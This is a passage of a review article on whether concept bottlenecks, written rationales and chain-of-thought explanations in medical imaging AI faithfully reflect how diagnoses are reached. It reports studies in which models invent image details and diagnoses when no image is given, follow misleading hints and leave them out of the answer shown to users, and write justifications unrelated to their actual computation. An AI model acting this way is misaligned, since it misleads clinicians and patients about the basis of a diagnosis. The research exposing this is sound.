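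The main experiment used the bird photographs with a random quarter of the concept groups (22 concepts). The strict model was an independently trained bottleneck. The leaky model had 500 unnamed values beside its 22 concept scores, and its training included L_int. The strict model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly and the leaky model 73.3%, although their concept scores were about equally accurate, with average AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.937. Correcting concepts also improved the leaky model more. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the strict model was with every concept corrected.

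Without L_int, several leaky designs hardly responded to corrections on the incomplete list, and Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do this kind of damage. Training with L_int made even an ordinary network correctable. That network had no training penalty for wrong concept scores, but training with L_int overwrote 22 of its internal values with the true concepts, and those values came to match the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81. Tests on four further versions of image tasks, including everyday photographs and animals, showed the same trends, though none of the images were medical.

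For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five concepts with the largest weights in the last part of each of the two bird models. On average, the leaky and strict models had 4.31 of these concepts in common. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without L_int shared 2.01 with the strict one. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore sees little reason to count the strict model as interpretable but not the leaky one.

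### What a correction leaves hidden

The bird results show that corrections can be useful despite leakage, but they don't show that a doctor could tell from the scores why the leaky model reached its answer. The accuracy gap suggests that the model got about a quarter of the birds right only because of the 500 unnamed values, and a person reading the 22 scores couldn't tell which birds those were.

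Comparing the five largest weights doesn't settle this either, because many small contributions can add up. If five concepts contribute 1 each to a species' score and 500 unnamed values contribute 0.02 each, the concepts add 5 and the unnamed values add 10. The five largest weights could therefore be identical to those of a strict model even if most of the evidence came from the unnamed values.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that every explanation is partial when the list is incomplete, even a strict model's. Either model's explanation of the disease is partial, since neither list covers everything that distinguishes a malignant nodule from a benign one. But a strict bottleneck with a simple last part computes its prediction only from the listed values, so a doctor who has them can reproduce the prediction exactly. If the prediction is wrong because a finding is missing from the list, the doctor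 can see that it's missing. Parisini and colleagues also warn that a good response to corrections doesn't rule out leakage.

The difference matters most when the extra information is a shortcut. A side channel could carry information about the hospital's scanner, the patient's age or a surgical marking on the skin. Espinosa Zarlenga considers shortcuts a serious problem but sets them aside because they affect all neural networks. That is reasonable in a debate about network design, but doctors may look at the findings to catch a diagnosis that rests on something irrelevant. A model whose scores respond perfectly to corrections could still be relying on the scanner.

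The accuracy lost by diagnosing from concept scores alone varies widely between systems. Removing three quarters of the concept groups at random is a harsh test, since a radiologist choosing a short list would start with the most important findings. In Ali and colleagues' lung nodule study, using only the concept scores reduced accuracy very little, so there was little reason to include other information. In Irfan and colleagues' knee system, giving up the image features would be a real loss to patients.

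### Correcting one finding at a time

L_int covers only the diagnosis made after every concept has been set to its true value, but doctors will usually correct only one or two. In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed that meeting the two conditions for benign leakage doesn't make these partial corrections safe.

They prove that a correction can do arbitrarily large damage even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. In their construction, the concept score is wrong with probability p, and the shortfall in sufficiency is

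h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log (1 − p)

For p = 0.01 this is only 0.08 bits, but correcting the score while the side channel stays fixed raises the average squared error by at least n × p, where n can be any positive number. This is possible because the conditions measure information in bits, and a rare mistake involves few bits however large the resulting error. For a predicted probability, the increase is limited because the squared error is never above 1, but correcting the score can still raise the error.

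A side channel can turn a correction into a mistake. Suppose a network computes a knee grade as 0.6 × narrowing plus a side-channel contribution from the image. On X-rays taken at an awkward angle, it misses the narrowing and scores it 0 when the true value is 2. The side channel has learned to add 1.2 on such images, so the grade of 1.2 is correct. A radiologist who notices the narrowing and enters 2 raises the grade to 2.4, because the network now counts the same finding twice. L_int would discourage this if narrowing were the only concept, but with ten concepts it guarantees nothing about a knee on which the radiologist has corrected only one.

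Verghese and colleagues measured such effects on the bird photographs, using 80 lists of 50 concepts each and 512 random orders of correction. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the error on average. After training with L_int, correcting them all reduced the error slightly, but 91.2% of the sequences still included at least one point where the network performed worse than with no corrections. Adding the penalty for every harmful step lowered that share to 51.4%. Corrections did more harm when the list left more of the task unexplained.

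The harm was small on average. With L_int alone, the worst point along the way added about 0.005 to the average error, and the step penalty cut this to 0.0004. All three kinds of network named about 78% of the species correctly. But these are averages over all the test photographs, so improvements on some birds may hide larger errors on others. Training with L_int also made the concept scores a little less accurate, and the step penalty reversed only part of that. The rest of the evidence in the paper comes from artificial data, so we can't tell from it how often a radiologist's correction would backfire.

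A clinician could reasonably use a leaky network trained with both terms to get a better diagnosis by adding their own observations. But they shouldn't treat its list of findings as the reasons for the diagnosis, or assume a finding was irrelevant because correcting it left the diagnosis unchanged. A strict network with yes-or-no findings is better for checking reasons, provided it is accurate enough to be useful.

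Havasi and colleagues' side-channel network can give two diagnoses, one based on the named findings alone and one that uses the whole image. For the first, a small additional network estimates which side-channel values usually accompany a given set of findings, and the diagnosis is averaged over those values. If the findings alone gave a nodule a 30% chance of being malignant and the full network gave it 85%, the doctor would know that unlisted information had raised the estimate and could look at the scan again. The comparison only works if the named findings are yes-or-no values, since raw scores could carry the unlisted information into both figures. It also wouldn't identify that information, which could be a real sign of cancer or the make of the scanner.

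## When is a concept list or written rationale only a description added afterwards?

A doctor who sees "spiculated margin, irregular shape" beside "malignant" will naturally read the findings as the reasons. They may be, or the system may have reached its diagnosis without them. That depends on where the words stand in the computation, and there are four possible places:

| Where the words stand | Example | Effect of editing them | Effect of deleting them |
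|---|---|---|---|
| After the diagnosis | A language model explains a classifier's result | None | None |
| Beside the diagnosis | A multi-task network, or MDNet's sentences about cell features | None | None |
| Before the diagnosis, with the image still available | A model that writes out its reasoning and then answers | The diagnosis may change | The diagnosis may change, but the model can still use the image |
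| On the only route to the diagnosis | A concept bottleneck, or a classifier that reads only a caption | The diagnosis can change | The classifier has nothing left to work with |

Concepts or rationales can't affect a diagnosis if the model generates them after it or in parallel with it, and a diagram of the system is enough to show this. When the model writes its reasoning before the answer, we need an experiment to find out whether the reasoning affects the answer, because the model may use the text, the image or both. Real systems also combine these arrangements.

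### MedCBR: findings beside the diagnosis, an account after it

MedCBR (medical concept-based reasoning) is a system for detecting breast cancer on ultrasound images and mammograms. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, built it in three stages:

1. A vision-language model writes a report on each training image. It receives the image, the experts' concept labels, the diagnosis and a paraphrase of the BI-RADS guideline for breast imaging. A radiologist checked these reports.
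2. An image network learns to match images with their reports, to predict the diagnosis and to predict the concepts, of which there are 15 for ultrasound and 31 for mammography.
3. For a new image, a language model receives the predicted diagnosis, the predicted concepts and the guideline, and writes an account of the case.

With h for the features of the image, G for the guideline and E for the written account, the outputs are

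ŷ = q(h)

ĉ = g(h)

E = R(ŷ, ĉ, G)

The diagnosis ŷ depends only on the features h. If a doctor changed "spiculated" to "circumscribed" (smooth-edged) and reran the last step, the diagnosis could not change, though the account might. Concept labels and reports do influence the diagnosis through training, where they help shape the features.

Harmanani and colleagues also trained versions with a concept bottleneck. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

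| Version | Ultrasound | Mammography |
|---|---|---|
| Image network without concepts | 93.5 | 82.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 91.8 | 81.8 |
| Concept bottleneck, trained with guideline reports | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| Separate outputs for concepts and diagnosis | 93.6 | 83.2 |
| Separate outputs, trained with guideline reports (MedCBR) | 94.2 | 84.0 |

Removing the bottleneck raised the ultrasound figure from 91.8% to 93.6%, and adding the guideline reports raised it to 94.2%. But the network without any concepts reached 93.5%, and its results varied by 1.2 points between runs, so the concepts made little difference to accuracy on ultrasound. With guideline reports in both versions, making the diagnosis depend on the concepts would have lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on ultrasound and 0.9 on mammograms, and a hospital might well accept the smaller loss.

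### Two decisions in one output

The language model in MedCBR also makes its own decision. It is prompted to interpret each concept, infer the most likely BI-RADS category (a grade of suspicion) and recommend a follow-up. The category it infers can therefore disagree with the classifier's prediction of "benign" or "malignant". In one example from a test on bird photographs, the language model rejected the species predicted by the classifier because too many of the predicted attributes conflicted with a field guide.

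For medical images, the instructions begin "Assuming the diagnosis is correct", which makes them a request for a justification, and the examples in the paper read like justifications. In one, the classifier correctly called an ultrasound lesion benign despite a suspicious feature, and the written explanation was that such a feature can appear on its own in benign lesions. In another, the classifier wrongly called a benign lesion on a mammogram malignant, and the explanation was that the lesion's regular shape favoured a benign diagnosis but did not remove the risk.

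The problem is that both arguments are medically plausible. Harmanani and colleagues could measure how much the rationale depends on the diagnosis by giving the language model the same concepts with the opposite diagnosis. If the two rationales were equally convincing, neither would help a doctor tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one.

### Fluent accounts of wrong diagnoses

Harmanani and colleagues compared MedCBR with general and medical vision-language models that received the image and the guideline but no predicted concepts. They measured sensitivity, the share of cancers a system detects, and specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly identifies as benign. A radiologist who did not know the true diagnoses also scored the written accounts of 20 randomly chosen cases. Each table cell gives the ultrasound figure first, then the mammography figure.

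| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Concepts interpreted correctly | BI-RADS category fits the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 93.9%, 90.8% | 75.8%, 52.3% | – | – |
| MedGemma-4B | 35%, 45% | 85%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 99%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 30%, 42% | 0%, 53% | 100%, 100% | 98%, 90% |
| MedCBR | 82.5%, 78.7% | 94.3%, 76.0% | 95.4%, 95.2% | 86%, 80% |

MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, missed 65% of the cancers on ultrasound but still scored 99% to 100% for following the guideline. Qwen2.5VL-7B, a general model, did even worse on ultrasound, missing 70% of the cancers and getting every benign lesion wrong. The radiologist still rated its explanations as nearly perfect.

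This can happen because the scoring rules cover whether an account interprets its findings correctly, combines them sensibly and reaches the category that follows from them. Suppose a model describes a spiculated mass as smooth and oval and concludes that it is probably benign. Each step after the description follows the guideline, so the account can get full marks even if the model has missed a cancer.

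Harmanani and colleagues suspect that a model may write a more coherent rationale when it makes poor use of the image. Such a model can choose findings that fit together, whereas MedCBR's language model has to reconcile whatever mixture of concepts the image network predicts. A fluent rationale is good evidence that a model has learned the guideline, but it doesn't show that the model used the patient's scan.

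The evaluation used only 20 cases and one radiologist, so a single case can move a score by five points. The general models were also small and had no special training on these images. The paper reports one sensitivity for MedCBR but doesn't specify whether it is based on the classifier's diagnosis or the verdict in the text, whereas MedGemma has only a written verdict.

### XpertXAI: a real bottleneck with the wrong list

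A system can compute its diagnosis from named findings and still show the doctor the wrong ones. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) uses XpertXAI, a concept bottleneck model for chest X-rays, as the baseline for a successor. In the paper's version of XpertXAI, an image network scores 11 findings, and a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the scores) turns them into six labels, such as pneumonia. The explanation is the two findings with the highest probabilities.

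A finding can be probable without having contributed to the diagnosis. Suppose an X-ray has scores of 0.95 for an enlarged heart, 0.80 for pleural disease and 0.70 for absent lung markings, and the tree diagnoses a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Of these findings, absent lung markings are the strong sign of a pneumothorax, but XpertXAI would list the enlarged heart and the pleural disease. If the same patient also had cardiac failure, it would list the same two findings for that diagnosis. The list may describe the X-ray accurately, but it doesn't give the reasons for either diagnosis. The tests that led the tree to its diagnosis would have been a more faithful explanation.

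The successor, XpertCausal, appeared in May 2026. It models how diseases produce findings, then works backwards. A radiologist marked each pairing of a finding and a disease as strong, weak or absent. If yⱼ is 1 when disease j is present, the probability of finding k is

P(cₖ = 1 | y) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) ∏ (1 − ηⱼₖ)

where the product runs over the diseases that are present. The number ηⱼₖ is the strength of the link from disease j to finding k, and λₖ allows for findings with no listed cause. Training adjusts the strengths but can't create a link that the radiologist ruled out. For a new X-ray, Bayes' rule converts these probabilities, together with how common each combination of diseases is, into the probability of each diagnosis.

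In an invented example, λ is 0.1 for opacities and η is 0.5 for the link from pneumonia to opacities. Without any disease, the chance of opacities is 0.1. With pneumonia alone, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, or 5.5 times as high. When opacities are clearly present, they contribute the logarithm of this ratio, about 1.7, to a diagnosis of pneumonia. An enlarged heart has no link to pneumonia in the radiologist's table, so its ratio is 1 and it contributes 0, however obvious it is on the X-ray.

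XpertCausal lists the findings that contributed most. For an X-ray whose report mentioned a "hilar mass" (a mass where the vessels and airways enter the lung), it listed a mass and an irregular hilum or mediastinum, while XpertXAI listed a mass and opacities. XpertCausal used the same concept scores as XpertXAI but raised the average AUROC for the six labels from 0.74 to 0.80. An ordinary image network reached 0.68. A version of XpertCausal that learned its links from the data, without the radiologist's table, reached 0.76, but one of its stronger links ran from pneumothorax to the finding "unremarkable", which makes no clinical sense.

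Rafferty and colleagues judged each explanation by how many of the findings in the radiologist's report it included, and XpertCausal did best with short lists. This measure mainly tests plausibility, since a faithful explanation of a wrong diagnosis should contain findings that the report lacks. They could test faithfulness by resetting the two listed findings to typical values and comparing the change in the diagnosis with the change from resetting two other findings. They call a formal evaluation by radiologists an important next step.

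### Answers without an image

Many recent vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. The model may use this text to work out its answer, or the text may justify an answer it had already chosen. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that general-purpose models often commit to an answer early and then reinforce it. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that models often answered medical image questions less accurately when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly.

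One test of such reasoning is to remove the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 questions about images in 20 categories without supplying any images. On average, the models described visual details over 60% of the time without mentioning that there was no image. With extra instructions of the kind common in evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. It named diseases far more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Its common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

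On six standard benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images, and the medical benchmarks were the most vulnerable to being answered this way. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only language model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. It beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same benchmark, and it wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Although its explanations described X-rays, the model got its answers from patterns in the wording of the questions.

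A model that can answer without an image may still use one when it has it. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, therefore replaced each image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. This cost at most 6.5 percentage points of accuracy on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. (Models with modest accuracy have less to lose, which may account for part of the gap.)

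They also compared different kinds of training on 400 medical questions. The starting model got 56.5% right with the image and 34.5% without it. A version trained on questions about medical images, with a reward for each correct answer, got 58.8% right with the image and 54.8% without it, so it had mostly improved at answering without the image.

Zafar and colleagues gave their own model an extra reward when swapping the image changed its answer. It scored 63.3% with the image and 50.8% without. However, when they cut the images into patches and shuffled them, this model kept its answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the starting model. It also answers without reasoning, so its gains don't make any written explanation more faithful.

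When a lesion is erased from an image, a model may react to traces of the editing rather than to the missing lesion, so edited images need careful controls. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares images from which a lesion has been erased with images that have a control edit, and reports that control edits cut false denials after an unfamiliar type of edit from 43% to between 16% and 23%. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which uses everyday photographs, includes a control in which the image editor is not asked to change anything, because it can alter details anyway.

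Even an accurate statement in a model's text may have no effect on its diagnosis. *Hearsay* (2026) asked three leading models for diagnoses without an image and recorded their prose separately from the diagnosis field. Sometimes a model acknowledged in the prose that the image was missing but still filled in a diagnosis. This was true of 66% of Claude's made-up diagnoses in the setting where details about the patient's background changed the diagnoses most. Software that passed only the diagnosis field to a hospital record would lose the warning.

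### Editing the reasoning

A more direct test changes the reasoning itself. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, did this with two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, and a public set of questions about radiology images. For each model they used 1,000 questions, about half of them with fixed answers, mostly yes or no. The procedure was:

1. Record the model's reasoning and answer.
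2. Have another language model change one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and work out which answer the new text implies.
3. Give the edited reasoning back to the model as though it had just written it, and let it complete the answer.
4. Among cases where the edit implies a different answer, count how often the model gives that answer.

LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit to its reasoning in 73.5% of cases, and MedGemma's did in 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning without changing its clinical content altered only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's. So the reasoning text affects the answer in both models. The same can't be said of the accounts that MedCBR adds to its classifier's diagnoses.

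The way the researchers presented the edited text made a large difference. LLaVA-Med's answers followed it in 33.3% of cases when it was supplied as outside evidence, but in only 16% when it was introduced with the words "Your own earlier finding". MedGemma's answers followed it in 55.9% of cases when it was supplied as outside evidence. A published faithfulness score therefore means little unless the paper reports how the edit was presented to the model.

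The results also depended on what the researchers changed:

| Edited detail | LLaVA-Med followed the edit | MedGemma followed the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Size | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Left or right side | 17.2% | 47.4% |

The figures for edits to left and right come from only 29 and 38 questions. LLaVA-Med followed these edits less often than edits to any other clinical detail. MedGemma did the same only when the edited text was supplied as outside evidence. Otherwise, it followed edits to a finding's location or density even less often. A rationale that correctly places a tumour in the left lung may have had little to do with the model's answer about the side.

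Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that the reasoning of a model with high scores on this test can "carry clinical accountability". That seems too strong. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 10.7 words, and one example reads "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, that sentence already contains the answer. If the model's answer changes when the sentence is edited, the model may only be keeping its answer consistent with the edited sentence. Anything, including the wording of the question, could have led the model to "enlarged" before it wrote the original sentence.

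The test covers only the step from the text to the answer, not the step from the image to the text. When Bhowal and Mahanta replaced the image with a plain grey one and supplied the edited text as evidence, answers changed more often than with the original image, by 2.4 percentage points for LLaVA-Med and 12.4 for MedGemma. The original image had therefore kept the false text from changing some answers, though not many. *S-Chain* (2025), which separates medical reasoning into steps and measures the effect of each on the diagnosis, found that the diagnosis becomes almost trivial when the earlier steps are accurate. The hard part is reading the image correctly, and a well-argued text is not evidence that the model has done so.

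### Adding a misleading hint

Researchers can also add a false clue to the question and check whether it appears in the explanation. *EchoBench* (2025) tests whether models follow misleading input from users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed it 46% of the time, GPT-4.1 59%, and most of the specialised medical models more than 95%. These models are now old, but the figures show how often something outside the image can determine the answer.

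An explanation can still be faithful when the model followed a hint, as long as it includes the hint's influence. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that the model often disclosed the hint in its reasoning but rarely in the answer shown to the user. A doctor who reads only that answer would therefore usually miss the hint's influence, even when the model had disclosed it in its reasoning.

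Some researchers call a model's reasoning unfaithful if it omits a hint that influenced its answer, while others argue that reasoning can be faithful without listing every influence. Either way, the omission can mislead a clinician. If a referral letter suggests pneumonia and the model agrees because of the letter, an explanation that cites only "consolidation in the right lower lobe" looks like independent confirmation.

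Bhowal and Mahanta describe an earlier study that added hints to chest X-ray questions: a fake opinion from a radiologist, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image. Hints in the text changed the explanations more than hints in the image did, and accuracy was a poor predictor of explanation quality.

### A diagnosis computed from a caption alone

Developers can also have the classifier work from text alone. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model writes several descriptions of an image, usually five. Software removes the category names from them, and a separate text classifier predicts the category from the remaining text. The classifier never receives the image. An earlier design combined a written explanation with image features, so its answer could draw on image information that was missing from the explanation.

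To find which phrases matter, the researchers erased a phrase and measured how far the category's score fell. Unlike XpertXAI's list of probable findings, this ranks phrases by their effect on the prediction. In each of three datasets, they also tested edits on the 20 categories the classifier most often got wrong. Adding one typical phrase for the correct category raised accuracy from 60.6% to 72.8% for flowers, from 41.7% to 55.5% for birds and from 62.3% to 75.2% for everyday photographs.

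Those gains confirm that the prediction depends on the words. But they are a poor estimate of what a doctor's corrections would achieve, because the researchers chose each phrase to match the correct category, not what the image showed. Adding "spiculated margin" to the caption of every malignant nodule would also raise accuracy, even for nodules with smooth edges.

The design, which Cagliyan and colleagues call leakage-free by construction, rules out hidden decimals and side channels, and training the classifier can't alter the captions. But a vision-language model that recognises a species may describe its usual markings even when they aren't visible, and the model's wording can contain clues to the name that the software removed. With medical images, the text could contain findings that the model inferred from the patient's apparent age or the type of scanner. The doctor would have a faithful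 record of how the words led to the diagnosis but would still need to check the words against the scan.

The tests used no medical images. The method reached 76.9% on birds, about 10 points below the best image-based bottleneck in the comparison, but was slightly ahead on photographs of food. The most similar medical method is the skin lesion system of Patrício and colleagues, which turns scored findings into words before a language model chooses a diagnosis.

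### Reasoning learned from reports

Radiology reports usually give findings and conclusions without the reasoning that connects them. Luo, He and colleagues (2025) tried to supply that reasoning in *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning*. Their system, DiagCoT, first learns to write reports on chest X-rays. A larger "teacher" model then receives an X-ray and its real report, and writes reasoning meant to lead to a matching report. If the result doesn't match, the teacher can revise it up to three times. Another model discards reasoning that conflicts with the real report, and DiagCoT trains on the rest.

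In the last stage, DiagCoT writes reasoning and a report for each X-ray and receives a reward:

R = R_format + R_accuracy

R_format depends on whether the output has a reasoning part and an answer part. R_accuracy depends on how closely the report's wording matches that of the real report. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the reasoning is true or whether the report follows from it.

The teacher already had the answer when it wrote the reasoning, much as MedCBR's language model has the diagnosis, so DiagCoT learns from justifications. Its reports can still depend on its own reasoning, because it writes that reasoning before it has an answer. Training without the reasoning examples produced reports that were less like the real ones. The examples may have helped by making the model go through the lungs, heart and bones in order, or just by providing more text to learn from.

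DiagCoT's results cover the wording of reports, the location of pneumonia and the classification of 14 findings. Its average AUROC for classification was 0.63, and a competing model scored almost the same. An edit test like Bhowal and Mahanta's would be easy to add by changing "no pleural effusion" in DiagCoT's reasoning and checking whether the report changes.

### Naming what a finished classifier relies on

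All of these designs require a new model. Hospitals also use classifiers that they can't retrain, and for those an explanation has to come afterwards. Such an explanation can still be faithful if researchers test it against the classifier. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, propose a method called LAD (language-anchored decomposition) that leaves the classifier unchanged:

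1. A language model proposes 25 visual phrases for each diagnosis, such as "drusen-like structures" (yellow deposits in the retina) for macular degeneration.
2. A vision-language model scores how well each phrase fits each part of the image. These scores form a matrix S, with a row for each position and a column for each phrase.
3. The method looks for a pattern of the classifier's features to go with each phrase. If A contains the features at every position, it finds the non-negative matrix W that makes S Wᵀ as close as possible to A.
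4. For a new image, it keeps W fixed and estimates how strongly each pattern is present at each position.

The researchers then remove the most important patterns and measure how much the prediction worsens. On this deletion test, where higher is better, LAD scored 0.954 on retinal photographs, and the best of three methods that don't name their patterns scored 0.863. On everyday photographs, that method scored 0.939 and LAD scored 0.902. When Akash and colleagues let LAD learn S from the classifier's features instead of taking it from the phrases, its score on everyday photographs fell to 0.507. So the phrases do more than label patterns that the method would have found anyway.

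A high deletion score means that the classifier relies on the patterns, but it doesn't establish that "drusen-like structures" is the right name for one of them. That depends on how well the vision-language model recognises drusen. For retinal images that model was BiomedCLIP, whose scores were only slightly better than chance for many medical concepts in Nie and colleagues' tests. Running LAD with nonsense phrases would help show how much of its value comes from the names and how much from having 25 different maps.

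The percentages that LAD displays can also mislead. They give each phrase's share in reconstructing the features:

share of phrase k = |Sₖ| |Wₖ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼ| |Wⱼ|

Here Sₖ and Wₖ are the columns of S and W for phrase k, S is estimated for the new image, and the bars denote length. The formula leaves out the weights of the classifier's last layer, so a pattern that fills the image but hardly affects the diagnosis could have the largest share. XpertXAI has another form of the same problem.

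### What descriptions are good for

A post-hoc description is most useful as a lead to investigate. An auditor could run LAD on a few hundred retinal photographs that a classifier got wrong and look for names that recur. If "bright camera reflection" recurred, the auditor could remove the reflections from some photographs, make control edits elsewhere in others, and check which diagnoses changed. Even a roughly correct name would save the auditor a long search. Named concepts similarly helped Kim and colleagues explain why a network overrated mild cases of diabetic retinopathy.

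LAD's medical phrases come from a language model that lists attributes of each disease, so they are unlikely to include a reflection, a printed label or a surgical marking. The auditor would need to add phrases for suspected shortcuts like these by hand. If a classifier relies on a shortcut that isn't on the list, the method can only describe it in terms of the disease, and the faulty classifier may then appear to have good clinical reasons.

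Findings predicted alongside a diagnosis can serve as a consistency check for individual patients. If MedCBR predicts a smooth, regular mass but also calls it malignant, a radiologist has a reason to look again, even though the findings played no part in the diagnosis. Agreement between the findings and the diagnosis is less informative, because both are predicted from the same image features and can be wrong together. The findings can also serve as a draft for the radiologist's report, where it only matters whether each one is really in the image.

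The wording on the screen should match how the system reached its diagnosis. "Malignant because of a spiculated margin" implies that the diagnosis depended on the margin, and MedCBR's design can't support that claim. "Malignant; the system also detected a spiculated margin" is accurate, and a doctor can check the margin without assuming that correcting this finding would change the diagnosis.

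## Do concept explanations help clinicians?

Clinicians mostly like concept explanations and trust systems more when they get them. The measured gains in diagnostic accuracy are small, and hardly anyone has tested whether concept explanations help doctors notice and reject wrong advice. Researchers have to measure these outcomes separately, because a doctor who likes and trusts an explanation may also make a mistake by following it.

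### What 51 studies measured

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies published up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and similar methods appear in 37 of them, and concept explanations in six. The table counts the studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
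|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Clinicians found it useful for their work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinicians trusted the system more | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinicians made better decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinicians resisted wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The evidence in the row on decisions is weaker than it looks, because some of those studies compared AI plus explanations with no AI. The improvement may have come from the AI's diagnosis rather than the explanation. Clinicians' ratings can also be unreliable. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, participants often overestimated how well they understood an AI's output.

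The studies are also small, with a median of ten participants, and the reviewers rated about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias. The largest study randomly assigned its 118 participants to different kinds of explanation, but they weren't medical experts. The reviewers found no randomised controlled trial of explanations in clinical care. Many developers don't evaluate their explanations at all. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* (2026) found that only 17 of 387 studies reported doing more than presenting the explanation.

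The largest concept study in the review, by Bashir and colleagues, had 46 participants at six hospitals. They used a system that pointed out anatomical landmarks and commented on image quality in ultrasound scans of fetal growth, and judged these explanations useful in 75% of cases. This is good evidence that clinicians value such explanations in conditions close to real work, but the review lists the study only under understanding and usefulness, not under trust, decisions or resistance to wrong advice. In a smaller study, five gastroenterologists preferred concept explanations to heatmaps.

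The reviewers conclude that explanations based on concepts or example cases support good judgement without making clinicians complacent. For concepts, this conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because none of the five concept studies in their table of methods appears in their list of studies that looked at resistance to wrong advice.

### Four small studies of prostate MRI

In *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?*, the reviewers' most direct comparison between heatmaps and concepts, Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2024) had ten radiologists assess heatmaps and related methods for prostate MRI. The radiologists found the methods hard to understand, did not trust them and saw no clinical use for them, mainly because the methods marked the wrong places. The radiologists wanted explanations that were precise, consistent and robust against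 noise. An earlier study by the same group, also with ten readers, found that heatmaps and similar explanations did not improve lesion detection.

In *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI*, Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2023) justified their network's output with features from PI-RADS, the standard system for grading how suspicious a prostate lesion looks. According to the review, results with their seven readers were positive for understanding, trust and the accuracy of PI-RADS scores. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the team also hoped the explanations would expose obvious mistakes by the network.

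No reader compared concept explanations with heatmaps on the same network, so these studies don't establish that radiologists need concepts rather than heatmaps. A network that found lesions more accurately would probably get better ratings for its explanations, whatever form they took. One study had seven readers and the others had ten each, so a few unusually keen or sceptical radiologists could also change the result. The review also lists Grad-CAM heatmaps among the methods that Hamm and colleagues used, so the contrast between the studies isn't purely one of heatmaps and concepts.

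In a fourth study, *Evaluating Uncertainty-Based Deep Learning Explanations for Prostate Lesion Detection*, Trombley, Gulum and colleagues (2022) ran a pilot in which methods that account for an explanation's uncertainty improved lesion detection by up to 20%. The review leaves this pilot out of its comparison. Yet all four methods that the review lists for the pilot were also among those that radiologists rated poorly in 2024. Either radiologists can dislike an explanation that helps them, or the samples were too small to give a stable result.

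A better test would use one network and one group of radiologists, with each lesion randomly assigned either a heatmap or named findings.

### What explanations add to the diagnosis alone

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers must compare an AI that explains its diagnosis with the same AI giving only the diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* made this comparison in 2022 with 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists. Each diagnosed 15 images, one of them a repeat, in three rounds at least two weeks apart. They worked without the AI in the first round and received its diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also received the features it had detected, such as "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion", with an outline around the relevant area.

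*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists, each viewing 16 images, and tracked their eye movements. The table also includes two studies from other fields. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) tested nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar on estimating the age of a fetus from ultrasound. In a study described in the 2026 review, Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans with the help of heatmaps.

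| Task | Readers | Without AI | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, first study | 116 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma, second study | 76 | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain MRI | 35 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Fetal age (average error) | 10 | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

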